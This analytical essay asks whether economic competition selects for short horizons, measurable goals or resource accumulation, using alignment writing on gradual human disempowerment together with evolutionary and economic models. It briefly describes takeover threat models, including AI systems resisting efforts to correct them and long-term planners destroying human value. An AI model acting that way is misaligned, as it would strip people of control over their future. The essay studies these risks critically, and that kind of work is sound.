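# Does competition favour short horizons, measurable goals or resource accumulation?

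## The argument and the three properties it merges

Competitive drift is a change over time in the goals of those who hold power, caused by some actors outgrowing or displacing others. Economists have long studied a version of it in which firms that lose money close, and biologists one in which lineages that leave no offspring end. Since about 2019, writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have asked whether advanced AI would speed up this drift and turn it against aims that most people share. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team at the AI company Anthropic, argued that humans could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed the goals of the people operating them. Duvenaud estimated a 70 to 80 per cent chance that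 humanity loses much of what it values by 2100.

### The argument in steps

A principal is the person or organisation whose goals an AI system serves. An obedient AI does whatever its principal wants.

1. AI systems become highly capable and stay obedient. A company's AI raises the company's profits, and a party's AI wins the party votes.
2. The principals compete with one another for customers, capital, votes, territory or security.
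3. Principals who chase near-term, measurable results gain power faster than principals whose aims are long-term and hard to measure.
4. The slower principals copy the priorities of the faster ones, or they shrink.
5. After enough rounds, long-term human aims steer only a small part of what happens, although no AI system has disobeyed anyone.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) illustrates most of these steps with a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that studies their cash flows and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly. Firms that hold back fall behind, so nearly all firms automate. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other until they need nothing from outside.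 Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose significance. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the machine economy uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch, an AI researcher, retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep pace with the automated firms, to argue that the order of events matters little while the pressure to produce continues. The story fits step 1 only loosely, because the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned in the software's early days to yield productive business practices, and a board probably would not recognise them as its own.

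Step 1 is an assumption, and step 2 describes much of ordinary life. Steps 4 and 5 follow from step 3 if it holds for long enough and no tax, law or other force moves power back. So the argument depends almost entirely on step 3, which combines several ideas in one phrase. "Near-term" is about time, "measurable" is about whether results can be checked, and the power that the winners gain is about resources.

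### Patience, measurement and resources

An actor's discount rate is the rate at which it values outcomes less the later they come, so a patient actor has a low discount rate. At a rate of *r* per year, a benefit that will be worth *V* in *t* years is worth *V*/(1 + *r*)^*t* to the actor today. A benefit of 100 in thirty years is worth about 55 today at 2 per cent, and less than 0.5 at 20 per cent.

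The discount rate describes an actor's preferences, whereas payoff delay is the time a strategy takes to produce a return. A very patient actor may still choose a strategy that returns money next week, because the actor can invest that money in something that pays off in forty years.

Measurability is how easily and accurately someone can check progress towards a goal. Counting vaccinations, for example, is much easier than measuring wisdom, which nobody has a good way to do. When a goal is hard to measure, people often use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually moves with the goal, as schools use exam marks for education. Measurability can change while the goal stays the same, since a new instrument or a better survey may let people measure what earlier generations could only guess at.

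Pursuing a resource-building goal leaves the actor with more money, capacity or influence than it had before, while pursuing a resource-consuming goal uses these up. Only the actor's own resources count. A programme that wipes out a disease makes the world richer but uses up its own budget, so its goal is resource-consuming.

With two values for each property there are eight combinations, and it is not hard to find an example of each.

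| Patience | Measurability | Effect on the actor's resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Measurable | Building | A sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's oil revenue for later generations |
| Patient | Measurable | Consuming | A disease-eradication programme that spends for decades to bring cases to zero |
| Patient | Hard to measure | Building | A foreign ministry that cultivates its neighbours' trust over half a century |
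| Patient | Hard to measure | Consuming | A foundation that spends its endowment on helping later generations reason better about ethics |
| Impatient | Measurable | Building | A ruler who wants the largest army this year |
| Impatient | Measurable | Consuming | A town that empties its reserves on a record-breaking firework display this summer |
| Impatient | Hard to measure | Building | A courtier who wants the monarch's private confidence before winter |
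| Impatient | Hard to measure | Consuming | An heir who spends a fortune on one beautiful year |

Knowing that a goal has one of these properties does not settle whether it has the others, but they tend to occur together. A result that takes thirty years to arrive is harder to check along the way. Money is easy to count and useful for almost any purpose, so goals stated in money are often both measurable and resource-building. A listed company's quarterly profit is near-term, measured and resource-building, so a writer with such a company in mind can say "short-term" without misleading anyone.

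The outcomes for other rows of the table are harder to predict. The wealth fund and the ruler differ only in patience. If competition works against patience itself, the fund should lose ground to the ruler. If competition favours measurable accumulation, both should do well, and the eradication programme should fall behind them, even though it is as patient and as measurable as the fund. A phrase like "short-term measurable goals" doesn't settle which of these predictions to make.

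### How the wording ran together

Much of the later writing goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Its first part is about measurement. Christiano asks the reader to imagine persuading Bob to vote for Alice, which can be done by trying many messages and keeping whichever works. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is a different kind of task, because there is no quick score for judging which attempt succeeded. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies against a score, so it widens the existing gap between goals that have a score and goals that lack one. Institutions already tend to favour goals that have a score, and machine learning adds to that tendency.

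People respond by building proxies, and with enough optimisation the proxies stop tracking what they stood for. In Christiano's account, law enforcement drives down complaints by suppressing them. Investors own ever more profitable companies, while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has changed the world. For a while people notice such failures and fix them. Later the fixing becomes too complex for human reasoning and has to be done by trial and error, which again optimises for something measurable. States that try to slow this process fall behind economically and militarily. Many people grow richer during this period, but human reasoning has less and less influence on what happens.

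Time enters the account at two points. Trial and error, Christiano writes, is powerful for "any goal that can be easily measured over short time periods". The merging does no harm there. Trial and error needs many rounds, and many rounds need quick results, so an experimenter with unlimited patience would be under the same constraint. What is short is the payoff delay. Further on, Christiano allows that the patching process may pursue its easily measured objective "potentially over longer timescales", a remark that would make little sense if the complaint were about impatience. (Christiano has in fact argued that selection favours patient actors.)

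Christiano also keeps resource accumulation mostly separate from measurability. One of his pairs of easy and hard goals contrasts increasing one's wealth on paper with increasing one's effective control over resources, so accumulation can itself be the goal that is hard to measure. The second part of the essay covers patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Christiano explains these by a separate mechanism, in which whatever tends to increase its influence comes to dominate unless something holds it back. He needs "easily measured" to explain why machine learning would help some goals more than others, which a claim about discount rates could not explain.

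The essay also concerns a world that has failed at intent alignment, which means making AI systems try to do what their principals want. The obedient AI in step 1 was added later. Clarke (2020) hinted at it in a footnote to *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, where he worried that the first part of Christiano's story could come true even if intent alignment were solved, but he left the question for later.

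Clarke's main question was why people would not simply change course once they saw things going wrong. The post offers five mechanisms that could lock in a bad path: short-term incentives combined with a collective action problem, capture of regulators, honest doubt about whether anything is wrong, dependence on the systems, and resistance from the systems themselves. The first mechanism brought the language of horizons into the argument. Clarke writes that most actors have some short-term objectives, such as profit or re-election, and will use AI to pursue them. An actor that sees the danger and abstains will fall behind on those objectives "and therefore lose influence", because rivals outcompete it or voters remove it.

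The "therefore" holds for Clarke's two examples because profit and office provide resources as well as being near-term goals. An actor that falls behind on them has less money or power for whatever it wants next. Other short-term objectives have no such effect. For example, the town that stages a smaller firework display loses no influence and keeps its reserves. So Clarke's claim about "short-term" goals is also a claim about goals that build resources. For the politician, "short-term" also refers to a test by voters on a set date, which a patient politician has to pass too.

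The collective action problem doesn't require impatience either. Suppose ten firms can each deploy a harmful system. Deploying earns a firm 3 units now and costs each of the ten firms, itself included, 1 unit in twenty years. If all ten have a discount rate of zero, the distant cost counts in full, but each firm still gains 2 units by deploying, whatever the others do. When all ten deploy, each ends up 7 units worse off than if none had, because most of the cost of each deployment falls on the other firms. Patience can help if the firms interact repeatedly and can punish one another for defecting, since a patient firm gives more weight to future punishment, but that is a separate mechanism with its own conditions.

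Clarke illustrates the mechanism with predictive policing. Police departments in the United States use algorithms that are biased against people of colour. Fairness is hard to measure, and nobody knows how to build an algorithm that pursues it. Departments with crime targets and limited budgets do better on those targets by buying cheap software than by hiring staff to think about bias. A chief who sees the problem and acts on it risks a rise in reported crime and a damaged career.

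Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on Clarke's post that this might not be a case of short-term incentives. Shah asked whether readers with dictatorial power, weighing the long-term effects, would really choose higher crime, higher costs and purely human bias over lower crime, lower costs and algorithmic bias. Shah called the point somewhat of a nitpick and claimed little knowledge of the actual numbers. Clarke agreed that an algorithm with an easily measured goal may sometimes be the better choice on reflection, and added that one would also have to consider the risk of entrenching such algorithms or setting a precedent for them.

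Shah's question, whether a decision would change if the decision-maker were fully patient and had no rivals, is a useful test well beyond policing. If the decision would stay the same, neither impatience nor competition explains it. The policing case is hard to judge without numbers, but under those conditions reported crime would clearly still be easy to count, fairness would still be hard to count, and the chief's superiors would still reward what they can count.

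The same looseness affects Clarke's historical cases. Clarke lists the adoption of farming under short-term incentives, and farming arguably worsened human life on average for thousands of years through epidemics, physical strain and poorer diets. But farming communities grew larger than their foraging neighbours and displaced them. Their advantage was in numbers and military strength, and it lasted for millennia. Farming is also not an obviously impatient way to get food, since a farmer sows months before eating.

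In New Zealand, Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. The Musket Wars devastated tribes that had no guns, so each tribe had reason to trade, although the sales left the Māori as a whole worse off. In 1848 alone the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Even a chief who cared only about the year 1900 would have needed muskets for his tribe to survive until then. The British won, and by Clarke's own account they could use the land to increase their influence in the longer term.

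Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, separated two of the ideas in a comment on Clarke's post. She wrote that any actor seeking economic, political or military gain can expect large returns from long-term planning, and so has a strong incentive to build AI systems that can do it. These systems, she argued, benefit whoever deploys them in the short term but destroy all human value in the long term. On this view, competition rewards skill at long-term planning even when the decision to deploy the planner is short-sighted.

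None of this weakens Clarke's own conclusion much. Clarke needs "short-term incentives" to explain why actors who foresee the harm go ahead anyway, and a need for resources, an approaching election or harm that falls on others would each explain it. Which explanation is right hardly affects the prediction that they will deploy, but it does affect which remedies would work. For example, longer terms of office or more patient shareholders would not change the incentives of a police chief whose superiors can count crimes but have no way to measure fairness.

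In 2021, Critch merged the three properties more closely. In the discussion beneath his post, he described a dynamic in which "fairly myopic/nihilistic power-maximizing entities" quickly outcompete entities with other values. "Power-maximizing" refers to building resources. "Nihilistic" seems to mean having no further use for them, since Critch says elsewhere in the thread that entities whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to win against entities that value, for instance, people having good relationships with their children. He also brings in measurement when he worries that "hard-to-express values" will slip away and simple ones such as power-maximisation will take over.

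"Myopic" fits badly with the rest. An entity with a high discount rate wants its rewards soon and so spends, whereas one that puts everything it earns into further growth behaves like a very patient investor. Critch's other use of the word suggests that he meant narrowness of concern, which a firm can have with any discount rate. He calls profit maximisation a "myopically pursued goal in a tragedy of the commons", meaning that each firm looks at its own interest and ignores what the firms do together.

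Critch could drop "myopic" from the phrase without weakening his argument, which depends on a contrast between actors that spend something on human welfare and actors that spend nothing. His remedy, better bargaining among companies and states, does not depend on the actors being myopic either. He and Christiano disputed at length the separate question of how large an advantage the actors that spend nothing would gain.

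Some recent versions of the argument do not rely on short horizons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, attributes the loss of human influence mainly to "more competitive machine alternatives to humans" in almost every social function, in a passage that *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes. This competition is between humans and machines doing the same job, and it does not depend on how far ahead the machines' owners plan. Other versions still combine the properties. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) attributes unstable outcomes to "short-term incentives, competitive pressures, and asymmetric power" together, and gives arms races, environmental damage and financial crises as examples. But an arms race can continue even between two rivals who both plan centuries ahead.

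The clearest recent case is a workshop paper, Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026). Sahoo argues that AI-run information systems will amplify short-horizon, emotionally intense issues until institutions neglect slower and larger dangers, and cites Christiano's *What failure looks like* in support. That essay is about which goals people can measure, so a claim about measurement has become a claim about horizons. In an appendix, Sahoo says that policy myopia is "something stronger than mere temporal discounting". An institution may know that preventing a pandemic would do more good than responding to one and still underfund prevention, because attention goes to crises that people can see.

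Sahoo's equations bear out that second description. Human capacity to contest the decisions of AI systems, *C*, changes each year according to

*C*(*t*+1) = *C*(*t*) × (1 − *δD*(*t*) − *α*),

where *D* is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, *δ* is the annual loss from delegating, and *α* is a further loss that applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09, so full delegation combined with disuse would remove 17 per cent of the remaining capacity each year and half of it in under four years. Delegation in turn rises with salience, the amount of attention that the information systems direct to visible crises, and rises further as capacity falls. No discount rate appears in these equations. Their results are simulations from chosen parameters, so they trace what the assumptions imply and are weak evidence about what real institutions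 will do.

Sahoo's remedies also suit a problem of visibility better than one of impatience. They include prevention budgets that cannot be diverted to a crisis in the news, mandatory human deliberation on major decisions, and barriers to using economic power to buy political influence. Sahoo does not propose longer terms of office, which would be an obvious remedy if the problem were a high discount rate.

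## How to tell which property is selected for

Quarterly profit is a short-term goal, is easy to measure and brings in resources. If listed companies that pursue it prosper, we can't tell from their success alone which of these properties is responsible. Biologists face the same problem because animals' traits also occur together, and they have developed definitions and statistical methods to deal with it. These also apply to firms, states and foundations, with a few changes.

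### Selection for and selection of

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober illustrated the distinction between selection *for* and selection *of* with a child's toy that works like a set of sieves. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, describes it as four stacked platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. When someone puts balls of different sizes at the top and shakes the toy, only the smallest reach the bottom. These also happen to be green, but painting a large ball green would not have helped it through. There is therefore selection *of* both smallness and greenness, but selection *for* smallness only.

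*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. Selection for a trait occurs when having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection of a trait occurs when organisms with it have a higher average fitness than organisms without it, whatever the reason. For actors that compete over resources, growth in an actor's share can replace survival and reproduction in these definitions. "Competition selects for impatience" then means that being impatient makes an actor's share grow. Finding that many winners are impatient would only establish selection of impatience.

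Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that the distinction fails when two traits occur in exactly the same individuals. Every animal whose heart pumps blood also has a heart that thumps. They argued that natural selection has no mind and so cannot pick out the pumping and ignore the thumping. They accepted that a drinker who wonders whether the whisky or the ice is making them tipsy can find out by trying each alone. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that biologists do the same. They can ask how an animal would fare if its heart thumped without pumping, or pumped without thumping. When two genes always occur together, researchers can knock out each in turn and then both. "Selection for" describes a cause, and one of two traits can be the cause even if they are perfectly correlated.

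Sober's reply seems right to me as an account of what the claim means, but it also shows how demanding the claim is.

 

If every patient actor in some period was also a heavy saver, a researcher could not tell from a record of who prospered whether competition favoured patience or saving, however long the record was. The researcher would need a case in which one changed and the other did not, such as when a law forced patient owners to pay out their income.

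Clarke's farming example shows how easily selection of a property is confused with selection for that property. Competition selected for numbers and military strength, and the farmers' time horizon, whatever it was, spread because they had those advantages.

### The Price equation with shares of resources

Luque objects that picturing selection as a sieve, which stops some balls and lets others through, makes elimination look essential to selection. In Luque's alternative game, every blue ball makes two copies of itself each round, every red ball makes one, and no ball disappears. If the game starts with one ball of each colour, there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones after five rounds, so the blue share rises from 50 to 88 per cent. Large states and endowments rarely disappear either, but selection can still happen among them through unequal growth.

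The Price equation measures this kind of change. George Price published it in 1970 and later extended it beyond biology. Most uses of the equation count offspring, but Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it for a population whose members carry different weights. The weights only have to add up to one, as shares of total resources do.

Let *q* be an actor's share of all resources at the start of a period and *q′* its share at the end. Its relative growth is *w* = *q′*/*q*, which equals 1 for an actor that just keeps pace with the total. Let *z* be the property of interest, such as the actor's discount rate, and Δ*z* the change in that property over the period. Then

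change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*),

where Cov is the covariance and E the average, both with each actor weighted by its starting share. The derivation is short. The final average is the sum of *q′*(*z* + Δ*z*) over all actors. Replace *q′* with *qw* and subtract the starting average, which is the sum of *qz*. The terms in *z* now come to the sum of *qwz* minus the sum of *qz*, and this equals the covariance because *w* always averages 1. The terms in Δ*z* make up the rest.

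The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when actors with more of the property gain share from actors with less. The transmission term, E(*w*Δ*z*), covers differences between offspring and their parents in biology. For institutions, it covers changes in an institution's goals while it grows, as when trustees reinterpret a founder's wishes.

Suppose two actors start with equal resources. One has a discount rate of 2 per cent and grows by 8 per cent in a year, and the other has a discount rate of 10 per cent and grows by 2 per cent. The average discount rate, weighted by resources, starts at 6 per cent. Growth alone lowers it by 0.11 percentage points, because the patient actor now holds 51.4 per cent of the total. Also suppose that new managers raise the patient actor's discount rate from 2 to 3 per cent during the year. This adds 0.51 points, which is the transmission term. The average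 discount rate therefore rises to 6.4 per cent, even though resources moved towards the more patient actor.

In step 4 of the argument about obedient AI, slower principals copy the priorities of faster ones or shrink. Shrinking is part of the selection term and copying is part of the transmission term, so they need different evidence. Growth rates can show that some principals are shrinking, but showing that they are copying requires a record of what principals wanted at different dates.

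The equation is true by definition and yields no predictions without further assumptions. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. Only relative growth counts in the equation. If a disease-eradication programme made every actor 5 per cent richer, *w* would be 1 for all of them and no goal's share would grow.

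### Separating a trait from its companions

Covariance can only detect selection of a property. Applied to Sober's toy, it would give greenness the same credit as smallness. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, offered a way to divide the credit using multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the other measured traits fixed. With two traits the model is

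*w* = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂ + error,

where *α* is a constant. The coefficient *β*₁ is the difference in relative growth that goes with one more unit of *z*₁ among actors that have the same *z*₂. The selection term for the first trait then splits into two parts:

Cov(*w*, *z*₁) = *β*₁Var(*z*₁) + *β*₂Cov(*z*₁, *z*₂).

The term *β*₁Var(*z*₁) is direct selection on the trait, and *β*₂Cov(*z*₁, *z*₂) is how much the trait increases or decreases because it is correlated with the other one. For greenness in the toy, the direct term would be zero.

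Lande and Arnold tried the method on house sparrows that had died in or survived a winter storm, and on bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) reports coefficients between −0.27 and −0.52 for the sparrows' size, so the relative fitness of a sparrow one standard deviation larger than average was roughly a quarter to a half lower. In the bugs, longer wings lowered fitness (−0.74) while a larger thorax raised it (0.58). A study that recorded only overall size would have combined these opposite effects into one number.

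The method can only control for what somebody has measured. Svensson describes how critics in the late 1980s pointed out that a trait may get a large coefficient because it is correlated with an unmeasured trait, or because a third factor causes both the trait and success. Healthy male birds, for instance, might grow long tails and also attract more mates for reasons unrelated to their tails. Malte Andersson showed that tail length itself mattered in the long-tailed widowbird by cutting and gluing tail feathers, and males with lengthened tails did mate more. Researchers can't run a similar experiment on a state's discount rate. Sample size is also a problem, because field studies of what drives selection often need thousands of animals, and there are only a handful of great powers at a time.

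### Eight actors

An invented example shows how far the overall pattern can differ from the direct effect. Suppose eight actors start with equal resources. Each keeps a fraction of its resources invested, called its retained share, and spends the rest on its final aims. Each actor's resources grow every year by 10 per cent multiplied by its retained share.

| Group | Retained shares | Annual growth | Average growth |
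|---|---|---|---|
| Four impatient actors | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 8%, 8%, 8%, 2% | 6.5% |
| Four patient actors | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 8%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 3.5% |

The impatient group grows almost twice as fast as the patient group. But patient and impatient actors that retain the same share grow at the same rate, which is 8 per cent at a retained share of 0.8 and 2 per cent at 0.2.

Lande and Arnold's formula gives the same result. The impatient group scores 1 for impatience and the patient group scores 0. After one year the impatient group's share of all resources has risen from 50 to 50.71 per cent, so the selection term for impatience is 0.0071. The coefficient on impatience is zero, because impatience makes no difference once the retained share is fixed. The coefficient on the retained share is 0.1/1.05, about 0.095, because total resources grow by 5 per cent. The covariance between impatience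 and the retained share is 0.075, and multiplying this by 0.095 gives 0.0071, the impatient group's entire gain.

In the example, the impatient group holds about 67 per cent of resources after thirty years, and its share eventually levels off at 75 per cent. It stops there because one of the four actors that retain 0.8 is patient, and that actor never falls behind the other three. An observer who saw only the first thirty years might expect the impatient group to end up with everything. Only the actors that retain 0.2 see their shares shrink towards zero, and one of them is impatient.

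### When patience causes saving

Patience can matter even if its coefficient is zero. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* describes an animal whose leg length affects only its running speed, which in turn affects whether it escapes predators. Longer legs therefore help the animal survive. But among animals that run equally fast, leg length makes no difference to survival, so its coefficient is zero in a regression that includes both traits. By Sober's definition there is still selection for long legs, because having them causes survival.

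Patience may cause saving as leg length causes speed, because in standard economic models a lower discount rate leads an actor to save more. With the labels in the example swapped, the patient actors are the ones that retain 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. If patience is the reason, and becoming patient raises an actor's chance of retaining 0.8 from one in four to three in four, then patience raises expected growth from 3.5 to 6.5 per cent a year. A regression that includes the retained share still gives patience a coefficient of zero.

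So patience has a direct effect of zero here and a total effect of 3 percentage points a year, because only the total effect includes what patience does through saving. If a study reports only one of these figures, readers may mistake it for the other.

The overall gap between groups may match neither effect. Under the original labels, the patient group grows 3 points more slowly, but three of its members could be endowments whose charters force them to pay out most of their income. If patience still leads to more saving wherever an actor is free to choose, its total effect is positive despite the group's slower growth. To estimate that effect, a researcher should compare actors under similar charters, because charters influence saving and happen to be associated with patience. The comparison should not be limited to actors with similar saving, because patience affects growth through saving.

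Biologists use path diagrams to separate these routes. *Natural selection for earlier male arrival to breeding grounds* applies this method to a migratory songbird. It considers the male's arrival date, the female's laying date and the number of eggs, and measures success by the number of fledglings. The analysis separates a trait's direct effect on success, its effect through later traits, and any association that comes only from shared causes. These distinctions would also matter for decisions about goals. Someone who wants to make decision-makers more patient needs to know the total effect of patience. A legislator who plans to make every actor retain the same share needs the direct effect to work out how much of the gap would remain. A forecaster can often rely on the overall association, as long as nothing disturbs the causes behind it.

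### What a selection claim has to specify

Gardner lists four elements in any case of selection: the units, the population they belong to, the character that varies, and the measure of success whose covariance with that character drives the change. A claim that competition selects for some kind of goal leaves more room for confusion, because the actors can change their minds and people often describe the contest vaguely. Such a claim should specify at least the following.

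- The population. Impatience might help a firm against other firms in its industry while the whole industry loses ground to state-owned funds. Surroundings can even reverse the direction of selection. Svensson gives a hypothetical case of voles in which predators favour small bodies and crowding favours large ones.
- The resource over which the actors compete. Money, votes, territory and public trust don't always move together, and a government may gain votes by spending money that it will later need.
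- The source of variation, meaning why actors differ in the property at all. If every firm had the same discount rate, no discount rate could gain share. If the differences come from something that also affects growth, the association may mislead. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* gives the example of animals whose weight and fitness both depend on rainfall. The heavier animals do better, although their weight does nothing for them.
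- How stable the goals are. An actor that doubles its resources while adopting a rival's aims has done nothing for the aims it started with.
- The time span. A strategy that brings 8 per cent a year for a decade and then ruins its owner looks excellent in the ninth year.

### Firms and states do not breed

The best-known objection to this way of thinking also concerns the stability of goals. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that evolution needs faithful copying as well as competition over limited resources, and that corporations copy themselves badly. Much of a company's character comes from its senior officers, who cannot be copied when the company spins off a subsidiary. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can build up over about four generations before they are lost. DNA copies itself with about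 one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage has time to spread through a population over 768 generations, and another gene can then build on it.

Yudkowsky accepted that incompetent companies go bankrupt and that the survivors therefore tend to be more competent. He compared this to the night sky, where short-lived stars are harder to find because they have burned out. Long-lived stars do not pass on their longevity to new stars, so we should not expect stars to develop complex machinery for burning longer. He argued that the complex features of companies likewise come almost entirely from human design, and that bankruptcy adds only a little information about which designs work.

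That is a strong argument against expecting competition to shape firms as finely as natural selection has shaped the eye. Competitive drift requires much less because, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, a single round of selection can have dramatic results when the winning type already exists. For example, if a rare type of space settler expanded fastest, it could dominate the frontier without evolving anything new. Patient and impatient actors already exist, as do actors that save most of their income and actors that spend it.

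The Price equation also applies when nothing reproduces. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* counts an individual that survives as one of its own offspring, and *The 'algebra of evolution'* applies the equation to a single episode of survival among wild birds, with no breeding involved. An endowment that persists for a century and grows faster than its rivals gains share in the way the equation describes. It doesn't need descendants that resemble it, but its own traits do have to stay similar over time.

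How long an actor must keep its goals in order to become dominant depends on how much faster it grows than its rivals. Suppose one type of actor grows at 8 per cent a year, another at 2 per cent, and each starts with half of all resources. The faster type needs about 38 years to reach a 90 per cent share. If the rates are 5 and 4 per cent, it needs about 230 years, longer than most institutions have kept roughly the same purpose.

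Even a slow loss of goals also limits the faster type's share of resources. Suppose the two types again grow at 8 and 2 per cent, but each year 2 per cent of the faster type's resources pass to people with the slower type's goals and saving habits, and nothing passes the other way. The faster type's share then settles at 64 per cent. If more than about 5.6 per cent passes each year, so that goals last less than eighteen years on average, the faster type's share falls towards zero, even though its members' resources grow four times as fast while they keep their goals.

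## When a low discount rate leads to growth

According to step 3 of the argument about obedient AI, short-sighted principals gain power faster than far-sighted ones. Christiano (2013) argued nearly the opposite in *Why might the future be good?*, six years before his essay on measurable goals. He wrote that "what natural selection selects for is patience" and called this "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

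### Christiano's argument

Christiano was responding to a common fear that evolution will eventually eliminate all values except self-interest. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. Rather than start making people happy while he expands unchecked, she does better to acquire resources too, or join others in limiting his expansion, and pursue her real aim later. Since the two behave alike for a long time, competition does little to favour one aim over the other. It does favour both of them over people who care mainly about the near future and so have less reason to wait.

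He gave three examples. Patient investors accumulate more wealth than impatient ones. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. People who care what the government will look like in a hundred years will use their political influence for that, while others use theirs to win today's contests. On this view, the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will be the most influential then.

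Of investors, parents and politicians, investors are the best example of a low discount rate leading to growth. An investor who spends less this year owns more next year, whatever anyone else does. Extra children add to a parent's influence only if they grow up with similar concerns, and a politician who gives up victories today may be out of office before the later gains arrive.

Christiano admitted that history doesn't look like this, and he offered two explanations. One is that animals, including humans, follow drives that happened to make their ancestors multiply, and rarely plan backwards from a distant outcome. Similarly, organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand readily, while those that would expand only as a means to something else struggle to do so without compromising their values. The other explanation is value drift. Parents cannot copy their values into their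 children, and a foundation can grow only by hiring staff, who slowly pull its priorities back towards those of the population it hires from.

He expected machine intelligence to weaken both obstacles, because people could build systems that plan consistently and choose the values of their successors. In the comments he added that a competitor unable to reason about the future looks weak in the long run, unless it first wins irreversibly, for instance by killing everyone else. The commenter worried instead that the value-stable planners people could build in time might be too inefficient to survive among rivals with messier designs.

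### Thrift and the ownership of capital

Economists had studied the investment case long before. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, ended with a conjecture about families that live for ever and differ in their discount rates. A family whose discount rate is below the market rate of interest saves, because the interest more than compensates it for waiting, and its spending rises year by year. A family with a discount rate above the market rate spends early, runs down its capital and borrows as much as lenders allow, so its spending falls over time.

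Ramsey assumed that nobody could want more than a certain income, which he called bliss, and that nobody could survive below a lower one, the subsistence level. The economy can reach equilibrium only when every family is at one of these two levels, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". The thrifty are all the families whose discount rate is below the interest rate. The most patient family does not take everything, because it has no use for more income once it reaches bliss.

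Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a sharper version, without a bliss point. His households live forever, or care about their heirs as they do about themselves. Each has a constant discount rate, all earn wages and the same return on capital, and nobody can borrow against future wages. In the steady state, the interest rate equals the lowest discount rate in the population, and the household with that rate owns all the capital. The other households find this return too low to be worth the wait, so they save nothing.

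They still earn wages, however. If wages make up 60 per cent of national income, households that own no capital still spend 60 per cent of it. The theorem also describes a state that the economy stays in once it reaches it, but not how long reaching it takes.

Ramsey also worked out a case, relevant to value drift, in which people care nothing for their heirs, so everyone starts working life without capital and spends all their savings before death. Patient people still accumulate more during their lives, but their total capital as a group stays constant as long as the interest rate does. The advantage of patience therefore keeps compounding only if the actor lives longer than a human or has heirs who share that patience.

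### How fast patience compounds

The speed is easiest to see with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. An actor's discount factor is the weight it puts on satisfaction next year relative to now, so a discount rate of 1 per cent corresponds to a factor of about 0.99. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows that an actor with logarithmic utility and discount factor *β* spends the fraction 1 − *β* of its wealth in each period and retains the fraction *β*, which stays invested.

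If every invested pound becomes *R* pounds after a year, the actor's wealth is multiplied by *βR*. If a patient actor has *β* = 0.99 and an impatient one has *β* = 0.95, the ratio of the patient actor's wealth to the impatient actor's is multiplied each year by 0.99*R*/(0.95*R*), or about 1.042. The return cancels out, so this ratio grows at the same rate whether the economy is booming or stagnant, as long as both actors earn the same return.

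Suppose the patient actor starts with 1 per cent of all wealth. The ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes

ln 99 / ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 111 years.

The patient actor takes another 111 years to go from half of all wealth to 99 per cent. If the return is 5 per cent, its wealth grows by just under 4 per cent a year, while the impatient actor's wealth shrinks by 0.25 per cent a year. With discount factors of 0.97 and 0.96, the rise from 1 per cent to half takes about 443 years, so a small difference in patience takes a very long time to have a large effect.

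These figures can also be used to estimate how much value drift would cancel the effect. Over a thirty-year generation, wealth held at a factor of 0.99 grows 3.4 times as much as wealth held at 0.95. Patient people's share of wealth therefore rises unless more than about 70 per cent of their wealth goes to impatient heirs. With factors of 0.97 and 0.96, a loss of about 27 per cent in each generation is enough to cancel the effect. Drift could explain why modest differences in patience have had little visible effect in history. It is a less convincing explanation when the differences are large, although taxes, wars and legal limits on accumulation have also broken up fortunes.

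### When the less patient actor saves more

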